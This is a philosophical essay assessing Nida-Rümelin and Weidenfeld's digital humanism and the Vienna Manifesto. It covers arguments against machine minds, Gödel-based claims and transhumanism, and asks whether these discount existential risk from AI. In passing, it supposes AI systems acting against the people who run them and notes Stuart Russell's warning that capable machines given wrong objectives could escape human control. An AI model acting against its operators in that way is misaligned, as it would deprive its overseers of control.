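# Julian Nida-Rümelin's digital humanism, the Vienna Manifesto and existential risk from AI

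## The book and the manifesto

Digital humanism is the view that digital technology should strengthen human judgement and responsibility, and that nobody should treat it as a substitute for them. The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld make the philosophical argument for this view at length in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018). The *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) is a political programme that came out of a workshop at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. It has different authors, most of them computer scientists.

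Readers who worry about advanced AI may want to know whether the book or the manifesto gives a reason to discount the risk that such systems destroy humanity or permanently take its future out of its hands. The book can easily leave the impression that it does. In *Digital Humanism*, the English edition, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) place their view between "the apocalyptics" and "the euphorics". Their introduction names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking in the same sentence as the author of the novel *Robopocalypse*, as people who warn that robots will one day outdo humans and turn against them. A footnote adds the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who fears that an AI arms race could end in superintelligent software that spreads like a virus. In the next paragraph, they discuss whether software has consciousness and predict that people will one day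 regard the belief that it does as a modern form of animism. Bostrom's warning does not obviously depend on software being conscious, so the step from one paragraph to the next needs an argument.

### The authors and the editions

Nida-Rümelin is an emeritus professor of philosophy and political theory at LMU Munich, and he was Germany's minister of state for culture under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder until 2002. He was vice chair of the German Ethics Council from 2020 to 2024, according to the profile *Julian Nida-Rümelin* by the theatre Münchner Kammerspiele, so the English edition is out of date in introducing him as its vice president. He has been founding rector of the Humanistic University Berlin since October 2022. He also sits on the board of directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), which still listed him in April 2026. Weidenfeld, who is married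 to him, has a doctorate in American culture studies and teaches creative writing and film studies. Her field is immediately noticeable in the book, where chapter after chapter starts from a science-fiction film (*I, Robot*, *Ex Machina*, *The Matrix*, *Alien*) and moves from a scene to a philosophical claim.

The German original is subtitled "An Ethics for the Age of Artificial Intelligence" and won the Bruno Kreisky prize as the best political book of 2018. An Italian translation followed in 2019 and an open-access English one in 2022. *Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2023), roughly "What can AI do, and what may it do?", is an updated and expanded paperback of the 2018 book. Its new chapters deal with ChatGPT and the metaverse, according to a reading list from HeiCAD, a university AI centre in Düsseldorf.

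The core of the argument is older than the chatbots people now apply it to. In the English edition, the example of software that seems to have feelings is Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. In *What is digital humanism*, a later article for bidt on generative AI, Nida-Rümelin objects in the same terms to treating ChatGPT "as if" it understood a question.

### People as authors of their lives

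Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want to protect what they call human authorship. In the bidt article, Nida-Rümelin traces it to Socrates' assumption that people can think for themselves whatever their origin, gender or schooling. People are authors of their lives because reasons can change what they believe, do and feel. On feelings, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that admiring someone rests on the belief that the person has achieved something or has been unusually helpful.

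Reasons do this through deliberation, in which a person weighs reasons for and against and the result is open. If the outcome were fixed before anyone began to weigh, the authors argue, there would be no agents, only behaviour. To be the author of her life, a person must also choose her ends, not just good means to ends that something else has given her. One of their examples is a person with a job who takes up a course of study and accepts two years of going without for the sake of a life she has chosen and answers for. Their opposite case is the opportunist, who adjusts every wish to whatever meets the least resistance and in the end loses the authorship of her life.

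Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld admit that this demanding idea of freedom is not the dominant one. Most of the current discussion leans towards compatibilism, the theory that people can be free even if prior causes settle everything they do, so long as they can do what they wish. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reply that this does not fit the way people see themselves, and that without real authorship nobody could hold anyone responsible, or praise or blame them. A compatibilist will answer that compatibilism also leaves room for praise and blame. The practical side of digital humanism may not need the stronger idea, since one can insist that a person must answer for a decision without first settling the debate on free will.

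The book's story about an insurance contract illustrates that practical side. An employee misheard a customer on the phone and entered partial coverage that he had not asked for. The company's software treated the contract as concluded, although the customer had never signed it. It debited his account for weeks, and when he blocked the debits it sent reminders and then threats of legal action. Everyone who discussed the case agreed that there had been a simple mistake, but the process stopped only when a call reached a person who could intervene. The company later admitted that no human had made any of the decisions the letters seemed to express. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that companies should have to disclose when a customer is dealing with software, and that talking to a human should become a basic right.

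They nevertheless describe digital humanism as friendly to technology and want software to extend human authorship. In the preface, they present it as the basis for a third path of digital change, which they see emerging in Europe alongside a market-driven American model and a Chinese model that serves state control.

### Strong AI, weak AI and existential risk

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use the term *strong AI* differently from many writers on AI. They mean the claim that there is no categorical difference between human thought and computation. On this view, software can be conscious, make decisions and pursue goals in the full sense. It realises human abilities, meaning that it actually has the mental states involved, whereas a sceptic would say it only simulates them by behaving as if it had those states.

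They use *weak AI* for the more modest claim that software could in principle simulate all human thinking, perceiving and deciding, whether or not it has a mind. Elsewhere, "strong AI" often means a machine with human-level abilities and "weak AI" a program for a single narrow task. The authors reject both claims, regarding strong AI as a form of anti-humanism and weak AI as no real alternative to it.

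People usually describe the worry about advanced AI in different terms from the book's. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs as well as people across most cognitive tasks. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Both definitions concern what systems do and what happens as a result, and neither requires a system to have a mind. The denial of weak AI therefore bears more directly on AGI than the book's other denial, because only the denial of weak AI concerns the limits of what software can do.

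### The Vienna Manifesto

The manifesto began at a workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019. According to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, the university's Faculty of Informatics organised it, and more than 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society attended. The workshop had twelve invited speakers and covered disciplines from computer science to law, anthropology and philosophy. Participants discussed a proposal for a manifesto in the closing session and finished the text together online over the following weeks.

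The Vienna Manifesto, dated May 2019, opens by quoting Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web: "The system is failing". It warns that monopolies have formed on the Web, that social media feed extremist opinion and behaviour, that filter bubbles and echo chambers cut groups of people off from one another, and that privacy is disappearing while digital surveillance spreads. These complaints are about what companies and governments do with software, so the remedy is political. The manifesto holds that no technology is neutral, because designers' choices and economic interests go into every program, often invisibly, and that people "must shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs".

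Eleven core principles follow. The first five are political demands:

- Digital technology should promote democracy and inclusion.
- Privacy and freedom of speech are essential values for democracy.
- Laws, based on broad public debate, must make software accurate, fair, accountable and transparent.
- Regulators need to intervene against tech monopolies.
- Humans must go on making decisions that could affect human rights.

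The other six principles are about how scientists, engineers and teachers should work. They include cooperation across disciplines, openness towards the public, and computer science lessons that start as early as possible and cover the subject's effects on society.

The manifesto's fifth principle matters most for the question of control over AI. It covers any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights. Whoever makes such a decision must be accountable for it, and automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it". Taken literally, this is very broad. A platform that deletes posts automatically affects freedom of speech, so a person would have to make each of those decisions. The manifesto gives no test for which decisions count. It also doesn't specify how much a person has to do for a decision to count as theirs, and an official who signs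 whatever the software recommends would arguably satisfy the wording. The principle is addressed to institutions that might be tempted to hand decisions over, and it assumes they can keep them if they want to. It doesn't cover a system that acts against the wishes of the people who run it.

The Vienna Manifesto does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, and the abbreviation "AI" occurs only once, in the principle on curricula. These omissions reflect a different agenda rather than a dismissal of such fears. The manifesto offers no argument against existential risk and does not call it a distraction from more urgent things.

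Reading the book's philosophy into the manifesto would also be a mistake. TU Wien lists thirty-two authors for the manifesto, starting with Hannes Werthner of TU Wien and Edward A. Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, and Nida-Rümelin is not one of them. He and Weidenfeld describe their book as the groundwork of digital humanism, but the manifesto does not refer to it.

One sentence of the Vienna Manifesto is in tension with the book. It says that for many tasks machines already surpass people in speed, precision "and even analytic deduction". Deduction means drawing conclusions from premises, which is hard to describe as anything but a kind of reasoning, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that software lacks the capacity to be guided by reasons. The two positions can be partly reconciled. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld grant that computers far surpass some human capabilities, and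 they could say that a machine only simulates deduction. But the manifesto does not make this distinction or give any other reason to think that machines cannot reason, and it treats the automation of human cognitive activities as the revolutionary aspect of computer science.

### The initiative since 2019

The manifesto has since collected more than 1,000 signatures and is available in nine languages, with a plain-language version from an EU project. The Vienna group built the Digital Humanism Initiative around it, with a lecture series and two open-access books. *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), a collection of short essays, grew out of the manifesto and the lectures, according to the Parmenides Foundation's notice. *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024) is a university textbook. Nida-Rümelin puts the digital circulation of the two volumes at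 almost half a million. In January 2025, TU Wien hosted an event for another open-access textbook, for secondary schools and adult education. A separate network project in Bavaria has been gathering pace since early 2023, according to *Digital Humanism*, bidt's interview with Nida-Rümelin and his collaborator Klaus Staudacher.

Nida-Rümelin was absent in 2019 but has since joined the Vienna group's work. He wrote an essay for the 2022 collection and is one of the textbook's seven editors. His textbook chapter with Staudacher on philosophical foundations restates the book's position that digital humanists should reject both the idea that humans are machines and the idea that machines are like humans, and should neither attribute responsibility to AI nor let it make ethical decisions. The textbook also lists the control and autonomy of AI systems among its main concerns, alongside privacy and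 governance, whereas the 2019 manifesto had no separate heading for control and autonomy.

Writers on digital humanism disagree about AI, and the 2022 collection shows this most clearly. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin (2022) makes the critique of strong and weak AI his central argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote a chapter on the control of AI for the same volume. He takes up the manifesto's demand that people shape technology to human values, and warns that they may lose control altogether if they give capable machines the wrong objectives. Lee, the second name on the manifesto, contributed a chapter on whether people are losing control of technology. Contributors to an edited collection need not share one another's views, but three of this one's four editors, Werthner, Lee and Carlo Ghezzi,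 had written the manifesto. They evidently saw no conflict between digital humanism and taking a loss of control over AI seriously.

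## Whether software can think, decide and act

### Simulation and realisation

The case against strong AI starts with pain. A behaviourist holds that being in pain is just behaving in a certain way, such as crying out or pulling a hand off the stove. If that were right, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue in chapter 3, Siri would have feelings much like ours, since it responds as if it were disappointed or worried. Their counterexample is a dental patient who is in pain but holds still so as not to disturb the treatment. If pain can occur without the behaviour, the reverse is presumably also possible, and a system that shows the behaviour without feeling pain only simulates it. They think this would hold "even if that simulation were perfect".

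They also draw on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that someone could study a bat's brain in every detail and still not know what it is like to be a bat. They think this counts equally against identifying feelings with brain states and with digital states.

The dentist example refutes behaviourism, but many defenders of machine minds are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects inside the system as well as outside it. Functionalists can account for the patient in the chair, because his pain still makes him want to groan. Nagel's argument assumes that the bat has experiences, so it can't show that something lacks experience just because a physical description of it leaves experience out. Both arguments leave the question open for software. The authors settle it by appealing to practice, saying that people scrap old computers without remorse and that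 nobody has seriously proposed giving software rights on the grounds that it can suffer. That may have been a fair report of opinion in 2018, but it's weak evidence about machines.

### The Chinese Room

The main argument about thinking, as opposed to feeling, is the Chinese Room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass her slips of paper with Chinese characters, and she uses an English manual to work out, purely from the shapes of the characters, which ones to send back. The manual is so good that a Chinese speaker outside takes her answers for a native speaker's, but she understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also only matches shapes to shapes, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

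Searle's critics answered that the whole system may understand Chinese, meaning the woman together with the manual, the slips and any notes she keeps. The woman does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody supposes that the processor alone understands Chinese. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands it either. Searle replied that she could learn the manual by heart and work outdoors. She would then be the whole system, and she still wouldn't know what any character means. This reply is less decisive than it looks, because her brain would now be running a second set of processes, which can discuss Chinese stories but has no connection to what she knows in English. If she honestly says in English that she understands no Chinese, we still don't know whether those processes amount to understanding.

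Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would probably answer that they have already covered the whole system, since they deny understanding to the room as well as to the person in it. Someone who speaks Chinese refers to things with her words, pursues aims in speaking and forms expectations from what she hears, and they say that the room does none of this. They improve on Searle by specifying what is missing, but it isn't obvious that even the room lacks it. To answer any question about a story, the system has to keep track of who wants what and what is likely to happen next, and a critic of Searle will call that having expectations. They will reply that the room only simulates expectations, which returns both sides to their starting positions.

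### Syntax and the observer

In 1990 Searle went further and argued that a computer, taken by itself, doesn't even process symbols, because a mark is a symbol only if people treat it as one. The machine contains a sequence of electrical states, which engineers arrange so that people can read them as zeros and ones, and the zeros and ones as words or sums. A physical description of the machine includes voltages but no grammar, rules or algorithms. The syntax therefore exists only for an observer, and the computer itself has none, let alone any meaning. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept this argument and call it "radical, simple, and true".

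Searle thought that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the program's steps. But a computer running WordStar responds as the program should to every possible keystroke, whether or not anyone is watching, and a wall doesn't. That is an objective fact about how the machine works, and arguably all we need to mean when we say it runs a program. A physical description of nerve cells contains no grammar either. The authors accept this, since they say that intentions and reasons are not objects of physics, so they need some further reason to treat brains and computers differently.

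The argument also undercuts another claim in the same chapter, that a central difference between software and people is that software works by algorithms and people do not. If algorithms exist only for an observer, this can't be a difference between software and people themselves. The case against weak AI depends on that difference.

### Deliberation and prediction

The authors hold that a real agent must be able to deliberate, and chapter 4 explains why they think software can't. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, follows rules that fix each next state, so the result is never open. Many AI systems choose at random among possible next steps, but the authors rightly say that this isn't deliberation, because choosing at random doesn't involve weighing reasons. They conclude that software behaves but never acts.

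The difficulty with separating people from machines in this way is showing that earlier causes don't settle how people weigh reasons. The authors point out that people help form their own characters through their decisions. A determinist can agree and reply that those decisions also had causes.

Their other argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. If we could predict everything that people will ever think, we would already know tomorrow's discoveries, and there would be no real innovation. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin uses this argument against weak AI as well. But a deterministic process can still produce results that nobody predicted. Often the only way to find out what a program will produce is to run it, so even the programmer doesn't know the result beforehand.

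### What Gödel, Church and Turing proved

The arguments so far don't limit what software can do, so Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also need a case against weak AI. In chapter 5 they ask how anyone could still tell human and artificial intelligence apart if software could simulate every human ability. Their argument in chapter 3 already answers this, since a perfect simulation would still be a simulation. Their remaining argument comes from mathematical logic. In the afterword they describe the results of Kurt Gödel and other logicians as "a conclusive refutation of the weak AI thesis".

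A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so precisely that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel proved that if the system of *Principia Mathematica* is consistent, there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove, and that the same holds for a wide class of related systems. (He assumed slightly more than consistency to rule out a disproof, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough for the theorem.) In its modern form the theorem covers every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic. Gödel constructed a statement, usually called G, that is true exactly if the system has no proof of it. If the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. He also proved, in his second theorem, that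 a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, in finitely many steps for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula has a proof. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some".

The authors don't clearly distinguish these results. They write that some mathematical truths have no algorithmic proof. But Gödel's theorem applies to one system at a time, and a statement that one system can't settle is provable in another, if only in the one that adds it as an axiom. A machine can work in the stronger system as well as a person can. In his essay, Nida-Rümelin says that even first-order logic doesn't allow algorithms to write proofs, and he cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as the reason. Algorithms can write proofs in first-order logic,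 and the relevant limit is Church and Turing's finding that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a proof exists.

The plainest error is the claim, in a footnote in chapter 11, that people can easily find certain proofs that no Turing machine produces step by step. A small example shows why this is false. Take a system with four symbols: P, Q, an arrow for "if … then" and a comma. Its axioms are P ("it is raining") and P→Q ("if it is raining, the street is wet"). Its only rule is that anyone who has A and A→B may write down B. A program can write out every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, and check each against the axioms and the rule. The proof of Q is the seven-symbol string "P,P→Q,Q". There are only 21,844 strings of that length or shorter, so the program is bound to reach it.

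The same method works for every formal system, because each proof is a finite string and checking it is mechanical. A machine that lists all strings by length and checks each one will therefore eventually find a proof of every theorem. This would be far too slow for real mathematics, but the footnote is about what is possible in principle. If a formula has no proof, as with Q→P, the machine will search for ever. Anyone can see that the search is pointless in such a small system, but Church and Turing showed that no program can recognise every unprovable formula of first-order logic.

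### Lucas, Penrose and consistency

A better version of the argument comes from the philosopher John Lucas, whom Nida-Rümelin cites, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it from 1989 onwards. Suppose some machine could do all the mathematics a certain person can do. The machine corresponds to a formal system, and there is a statement G that this system can't prove. The person can see that G is true, so she can do something the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine can do all the mathematics she can.

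The weak step is the claim that she can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. By assumption, the system captures all her mathematical reasoning, so she has to know that her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

People don't know that their own reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system on principles he thought secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answered that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that what counts is the reasoning they would stand by in the end. They do correct them, but a good record of finding errors doesn't show that none are left.

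Turing had already pointed out in 1950, in a paper that Nida-Rümelin's essay cites for another purpose, that logicians had proved that every machine has limits but nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. The argument also requires more of a machine than weak AI does. A faithful simulation of human thinking would include the mistakes, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to a reasoner who sometimes contradicts herself.

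### Picture puzzles, translation and proofs

The book is right that a neural network which learns its own rules still runs on an algorithm. If logic limited what software could do, the limit would apply to today's AI models too, so it's fair to test the book's examples against them.

Some of the examples are out of date. In chapter 11, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld cite the puzzles in which a website asks which pictures show a street sign or a car, and say that software fails at such simple tasks because it has no perception. By 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich had adapted a widely available image-recognition model, and it solved Google's version every time. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also write that translation programs can never be perfect, because they don't understand language. Current language models translate long texts fluently between major languages, though they still make mistakes,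 as professional translators do.

The translation example is dated, but its reasoning is a bigger problem. The authors expect translation software to fall short because it lacks understanding, yet they also say that even a program that translates a sentence correctly hasn't understood it. If correct translation is possible without understanding, a lack of understanding is no reason to expect bad translations.

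Mathematics is a better test because the authors locate the limit there. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had put forward in 1991. Roughly, it holds that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment they focus much less sharply than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model's proof covers all dimensions. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. A day later OpenAI also had a version in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that such proofs break an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. The authors write that no algorithm can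 check hypotheses and beliefs for us, but an algorithm can always check a formal proof.

Earlier that month OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had set its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof and that only 21% were counterexamples. The low share of counterexamples matters because a computer can sometimes find one by running through cases, whereas a general proof may have to cover infinitely many cases at once. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld attribute Deep Blue's success at chess to a gigantic amount of calculation. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, a month earlier, also took a great deal of computing, with 10,000 AI agents working on it, according to *Quanta Magazine*. But Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the 372 results cost an average of $100 to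 $1,000 each.

This contradicts the authors' use of Gödel, though not his theorem, which limits any formal system that the model or a human mathematician might use. They write that we have to think for ourselves and can delegate only what algorithms can represent, but finding a proof that had eluded specialists for 35 years turned out to be a task we can delegate. The argument from innovation has the same problem, because software has now produced mathematics that nobody knew before.

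Whether the model understood what it proved is harder to say. A Lean check doesn't settle it, since Lean verifies proofs without understanding them. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a blog post about another OpenAI proof, criticizes the write-up for dwelling on routine preliminaries and then introducing the decisive idea as if it were obvious. This is at most weak evidence that the model didn't know which step mattered, since many human papers have the same fault and the model did have to come up with the idea. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that even perfect performance can be mere simulation, so for them success at mathematics couldn't settle the question. They can keep that position, but then they can't use software's lack of understanding to predict what it will be able to do.

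Even a sound refutation of weak AI would not rule out AGI, because a system could match people's performance without simulating all their thinking. The authors themselves say that Deep Blue doesn't even simulate human thinking, although it beats very good chess players. Even if some kind of human insight were beyond every algorithm, AGI would need it only if most cognitive tasks depended on it.

Success in mathematics doesn't establish AGI either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of claims about AI. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, published the day after OpenAI released the 372 results, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or could merely exploit a field in which a computer can verify the answers. Experiments would have to settle which it is, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on the question.

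### The concession in chapter 20

Near the end of the book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld concede that anyone who accepts emergentism can't rule out that software-controlled systems will one day have mental states and even "the capacity for insight". Emergentism is the view that higher-level properties, such as those of living things, can't be reduced to physical ones, although they never violate physical laws. They see no principled argument that only biological matter can produce feelings, beliefs and decisions. They compare the emergence of mental states in software to the development of a child, who probably has no beliefs at birth but undoubtedly has some a few months later. Their remaining objection is that attributing intentions to software would be a mystification at the current state of the technology.

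This is hard to reconcile with the Gödel argument. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin writes that Gödel's theorem shows that the model of a machine can't adequately capture insight and intelligence. If he is right, there is a principled argument after all, and no system that runs on an algorithm will ever have insight.

An emergentist might reply that insight could arise in such a system without depending on its algorithm. If that insight changed what the system writes, the computer would have to depart from its program, which a working computer doesn't do. If the insight changed nothing, the system would have insight and still prove only what its algorithm allows. In that case, human insight would be no evidence that people can do more than an algorithm.

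The two claims are consistent if "insight" in chapter 20 means conscious understanding and Gödel's theorem limits only performance. Software might then have a mind and still fall short of people in mathematics. But this would be an odd position for digital humanists, who would be giving up their principled denial of machine minds to keep a limit on performance that nobody has proved. They would do better to drop the Gödel argument, which fails anyway, and keep the concession. Strong AI would then be an open question about future systems, and they would need evidence from outside logic to reject weak AI.

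## The critique of Silicon Valley ideology and transhumanism

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld see strong AI as part of a wider outlook they call the Silicon Valley ideology, a name they admit is a simplification. This ideology is the belief that digital technology will deliver a perfected, predictable world. They think it leads to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to go beyond natural human limits, including mortality.

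### Salvation through software

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld trace the ideology to the American Puritans' hope for a world of the righteous, free of filth and sin. In the digital version, software engineers replace God as creators and promise a paradise without error or ambiguity. Its central values are transparency, predictability, economic success and patronage. The afterword describes it as a kind of technological millenarianism. Millenarians expect a radically new age to replace the present world, and the authors hear the same tone in entrepreneurs who present the digital revolution as the answer to economic, social and even spiritual problems. Its followers start from the humanist wish to improve people's lives, but they come to see the human condition itself as the problem and eventually want to leave human beings behind.

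Some people in the technology industry do talk like this. But neither the introduction nor the afterword quotes any of them, so it's hard to tell who holds the whole set of beliefs. A company may want its users to be predictable simply because that helps it sell advertising.

Even where the description fits, the religious roots of a hope don't show that it is false. An entrepreneur's promise that AI will cure a disease should be checked against the medical evidence. The religious roots are at most a reason to check more carefully, since people who long for salvation may settle for weak evidence. Humanism has religious roots too. The authors point out that the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola based human dignity on people's likeness to God, and they value human dignity no less for that.

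### Animism and mechanism

The authors see two opposite errors behind strong AI. Animism treats machines as if they had minds, as many Hollywood films do with robots. Mechanism, which the afterword calls the materialist reading of strong AI, treats people as machines. On this view, the brain is just a complex computer, and talk of beliefs and feelings will die out as science advances. The introduction traces the idea of a calculable world to the Pythagoreans, who thought that numbers ordered everything, and to the Stoics, who already had trouble fitting free and responsible people into a world of strict laws.

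The authors also warn about the consequences of believing these things. They argue that mechanism, taken seriously, would end the human way of life. In their view, if computers had feelings, people would have to treat them with consideration and perhaps grant them rights, which would hold up technical progress. Neither warning shows that the belief it concerns is false. The warning about rights is especially weak, because a machine that really suffered would have a claim on people even if honoring it was inconvenient.

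Many functionalists hold a position between the two errors. They think that people really have beliefs and feelings, and that a suitable machine could have them too. The authors come close to this view in chapter 20, where they concede that software might one day have mental states. A person can think that some future machine might be sad without thinking that Siri is sad today, which would be animism, or that nobody is ever really sad, which would be mechanism.

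### From Pico to Nietzsche

Towards the end of Chapter 19, which is about transhumanism, the authors sketch how the movement grew out of humanism. Pico praised human creativity and freedom in almost hymn-like terms, but the authors say that humanists have always accepted natural limits to self-development and followed Aristotle in defending the middle against the extremes. Transhumanists drop these limits. The authors name Friedrich Nietzsche as the famous precursor of this step, because his *Übermensch*, or superman, need not consider anyone else and can disregard the values of humanity.

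It is awkward to cite Pico in support of natural limits, because in his speech on human dignity God tells Adam that no limits confine him and that he may shape himself as he chooses. Pico was thinking of moral and spiritual ascent, so the authors can fairly deny that he was a transhumanist. But it is just as fair for transhumanists to claim him as an ancestor, as Bostrom did in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Bostrom plays down the link to Nietzsche, who had personal growth and culture in mind rather than technology, and thinks that transhumanism may have more in common with the liberal John Stuart Mill.

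Other transhumanists welcome the connection with Nietzsche. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner defends a Nietzschean transhumanism in a book on the subject. In his chapter for *Mensch werden* (2024), a German collection edited by Vogt and Frankenreiter, he responds to the suspicion that the movement is totalitarian by saying that its leading figures range from libertarians to social liberals and that none of them wants an authoritarian state. If he is right, the image of a superman who needs to consider nobody does not describe their politics well.

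Bostrom's history of transhumanism begins with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero searches for immortality, and presents the wish to overcome human limits as a constant of human history. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay in the journal *Umbau*, objects that this makes today's plans for enhancement look natural, and cites the philosopher Janina Loh, who calls the underlying picture of human beings a "trivial anthropology". A long history doesn't justify transhumanism, just as it doesn't justify war. Nor would a connection with Nietzsche refute transhumanism.

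### The wish for immortality

The authors call the wish for immortality regressive and narcissistic, because part of growing up is accepting that one will die. They mention the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an American organisation that preserves brains, hoping to revive their owners later, perhaps in a machine body. Sigmund Freud saw the idea of a double as narcissistic and cited Egyptian sarcophagi, which were supposed to make the dead immortal, as an example. The authors regard a robot with someone's brain in it as the modern version of such a double.

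This is an explanation of why people want to live for ever, but a wish with childish roots can still be reasonable. The authors nearly say so in the same chapter, where they remark that fantasies of omnipotence have often driven innovation and that the old dream of flying came true. Accepting death is wise as long as nobody can avoid it, but that acceptance has never been a reason to refuse treatment that postpones death.

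The argument is also hard to reconcile with Nida-Rümelin's own philosophy. In his chapter for *Mensch werden*, based on a talk from 2015, he insists that reasons are objective and not mental states. By that standard, a transhumanist who gives reasons for wanting a longer life deserves an answer to those reasons rather than a diagnosis.

Sorgner would add that uploading a mind to a computer is an extreme example of transhumanism. He finds it highly implausible, and complains that critics reduce transhumanists to people who want to become immortal on a hard drive. He defends the goal of a longer healthy life, which most people share. His complaint is only partly fair, since Bostrom, one of the movement's best-known thinkers, takes uploading seriously and has called the body "a deathtrap".

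The book's case against strong AI supplies a better argument against uploading. If software only simulates a mind, then anyone who has their brain copied into a computer and lets the body die is dead, and what remains is a program that talks like them. That would be a reason not to upload that doesn't depend on narcissism. But the argument is only as strong as the case against strong AI, which the concession in chapter 20 weakens.

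### Glasses, hearing aids and the human condition

The authors don't reject technology in the body. They count people with glasses, hearing aids or artificial legs as cyborgs "in a certain sense", and they welcome the prospect that brain-computer interfaces could let paralysed people walk again. They say humanists want to improve the conditions of human authorship, but within the limits of the *conditio humana*, the human condition. The chapter doesn't specify what these limits are.

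One common answer is that technology may restore normal abilities but not exceed them. Markus Vogt, who teaches Christian social ethics in Munich, explains the usual distinction in his chapter of *Mensch werden*. A hearing aid that restores a damaged ear to normal hearing is therapy, whereas one that picks up frequencies no healthy ear can hear is transhumanist. This distinction is clear enough but a poor guide to what is wrong. A vaccine gives a healthy body protection it didn't have before, and few people think vaccination violates the human condition. Vogt himself grants that the boundary is partly fluid and wants to judge cases individually.

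Sorgner rejects the distinction between natural and artificial people. He argues that humans have always been cyborgs, because parents give each child an "upgrade" by teaching it to speak, and because the body contains about 39 trillion non-human cells and 30 trillion human ones. Vogt replies that most people use "cyborg" to mean something that is part organism and part machine, and that learning a language doesn't make anyone part machine. Vogt is right about what the word means. Calling everyone a cyborg also doesn't help in deciding which new implants people should want.

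Nida-Rümelin's talk raises a more serious difficulty for the appeal to natural limits. He criticises what he calls crypto-normativity, passing off a value judgement as a fact about human nature. When the Parliamentary Council was drafting West Germany's constitution in 1948 and 1949, its four female members proposed equal rights for men and women. Opponents answered that equality was incompatible with the natural order of the sexes, when they should have argued openly about whether men and women ought to be equal. The same objection applies to anyone who rejects an enhancement merely because it goes beyond the human condition. The afterword's emphasis on how far human nature is unchangeable doesn't remove the difficulty. There is nothing to forbid if technology can't change human nature, and if it can, the critique still needs a reason why it shouldn't.

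They could base that explanation on authorship. In the same talk Nida-Rümelin rests his humanism on reason, freedom and responsibility, all of which depend on people's ability to be moved by reasons. None of them obviously requires people to die at ninety or to hear only certain frequencies. But some devices would damage this ability, and chapter 19 gives the example of the film *RoboCop* (2014). A company rebuilds an injured policeman as a cyborg. He is slower in combat than a robot because he first considers whether it's right to shoot, so the company's doctor gives him a visor that takes control of his body when fighting starts. A chip in his brain makes him believe that he is still making the decisions. The chapter contrasts him with the hero of *Iron Man*, who also has superhuman powers but controls his own programming.

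The visor is wrong because it takes decisions away from Alex and hides this from him. A device that a doctor had implanted purely as therapy would be just as wrong if it did the same. The same objection would apply to another of the book's examples, the American military's research into whether electric shocks to the brain can influence moral behaviour, but not to the better hearing aid.

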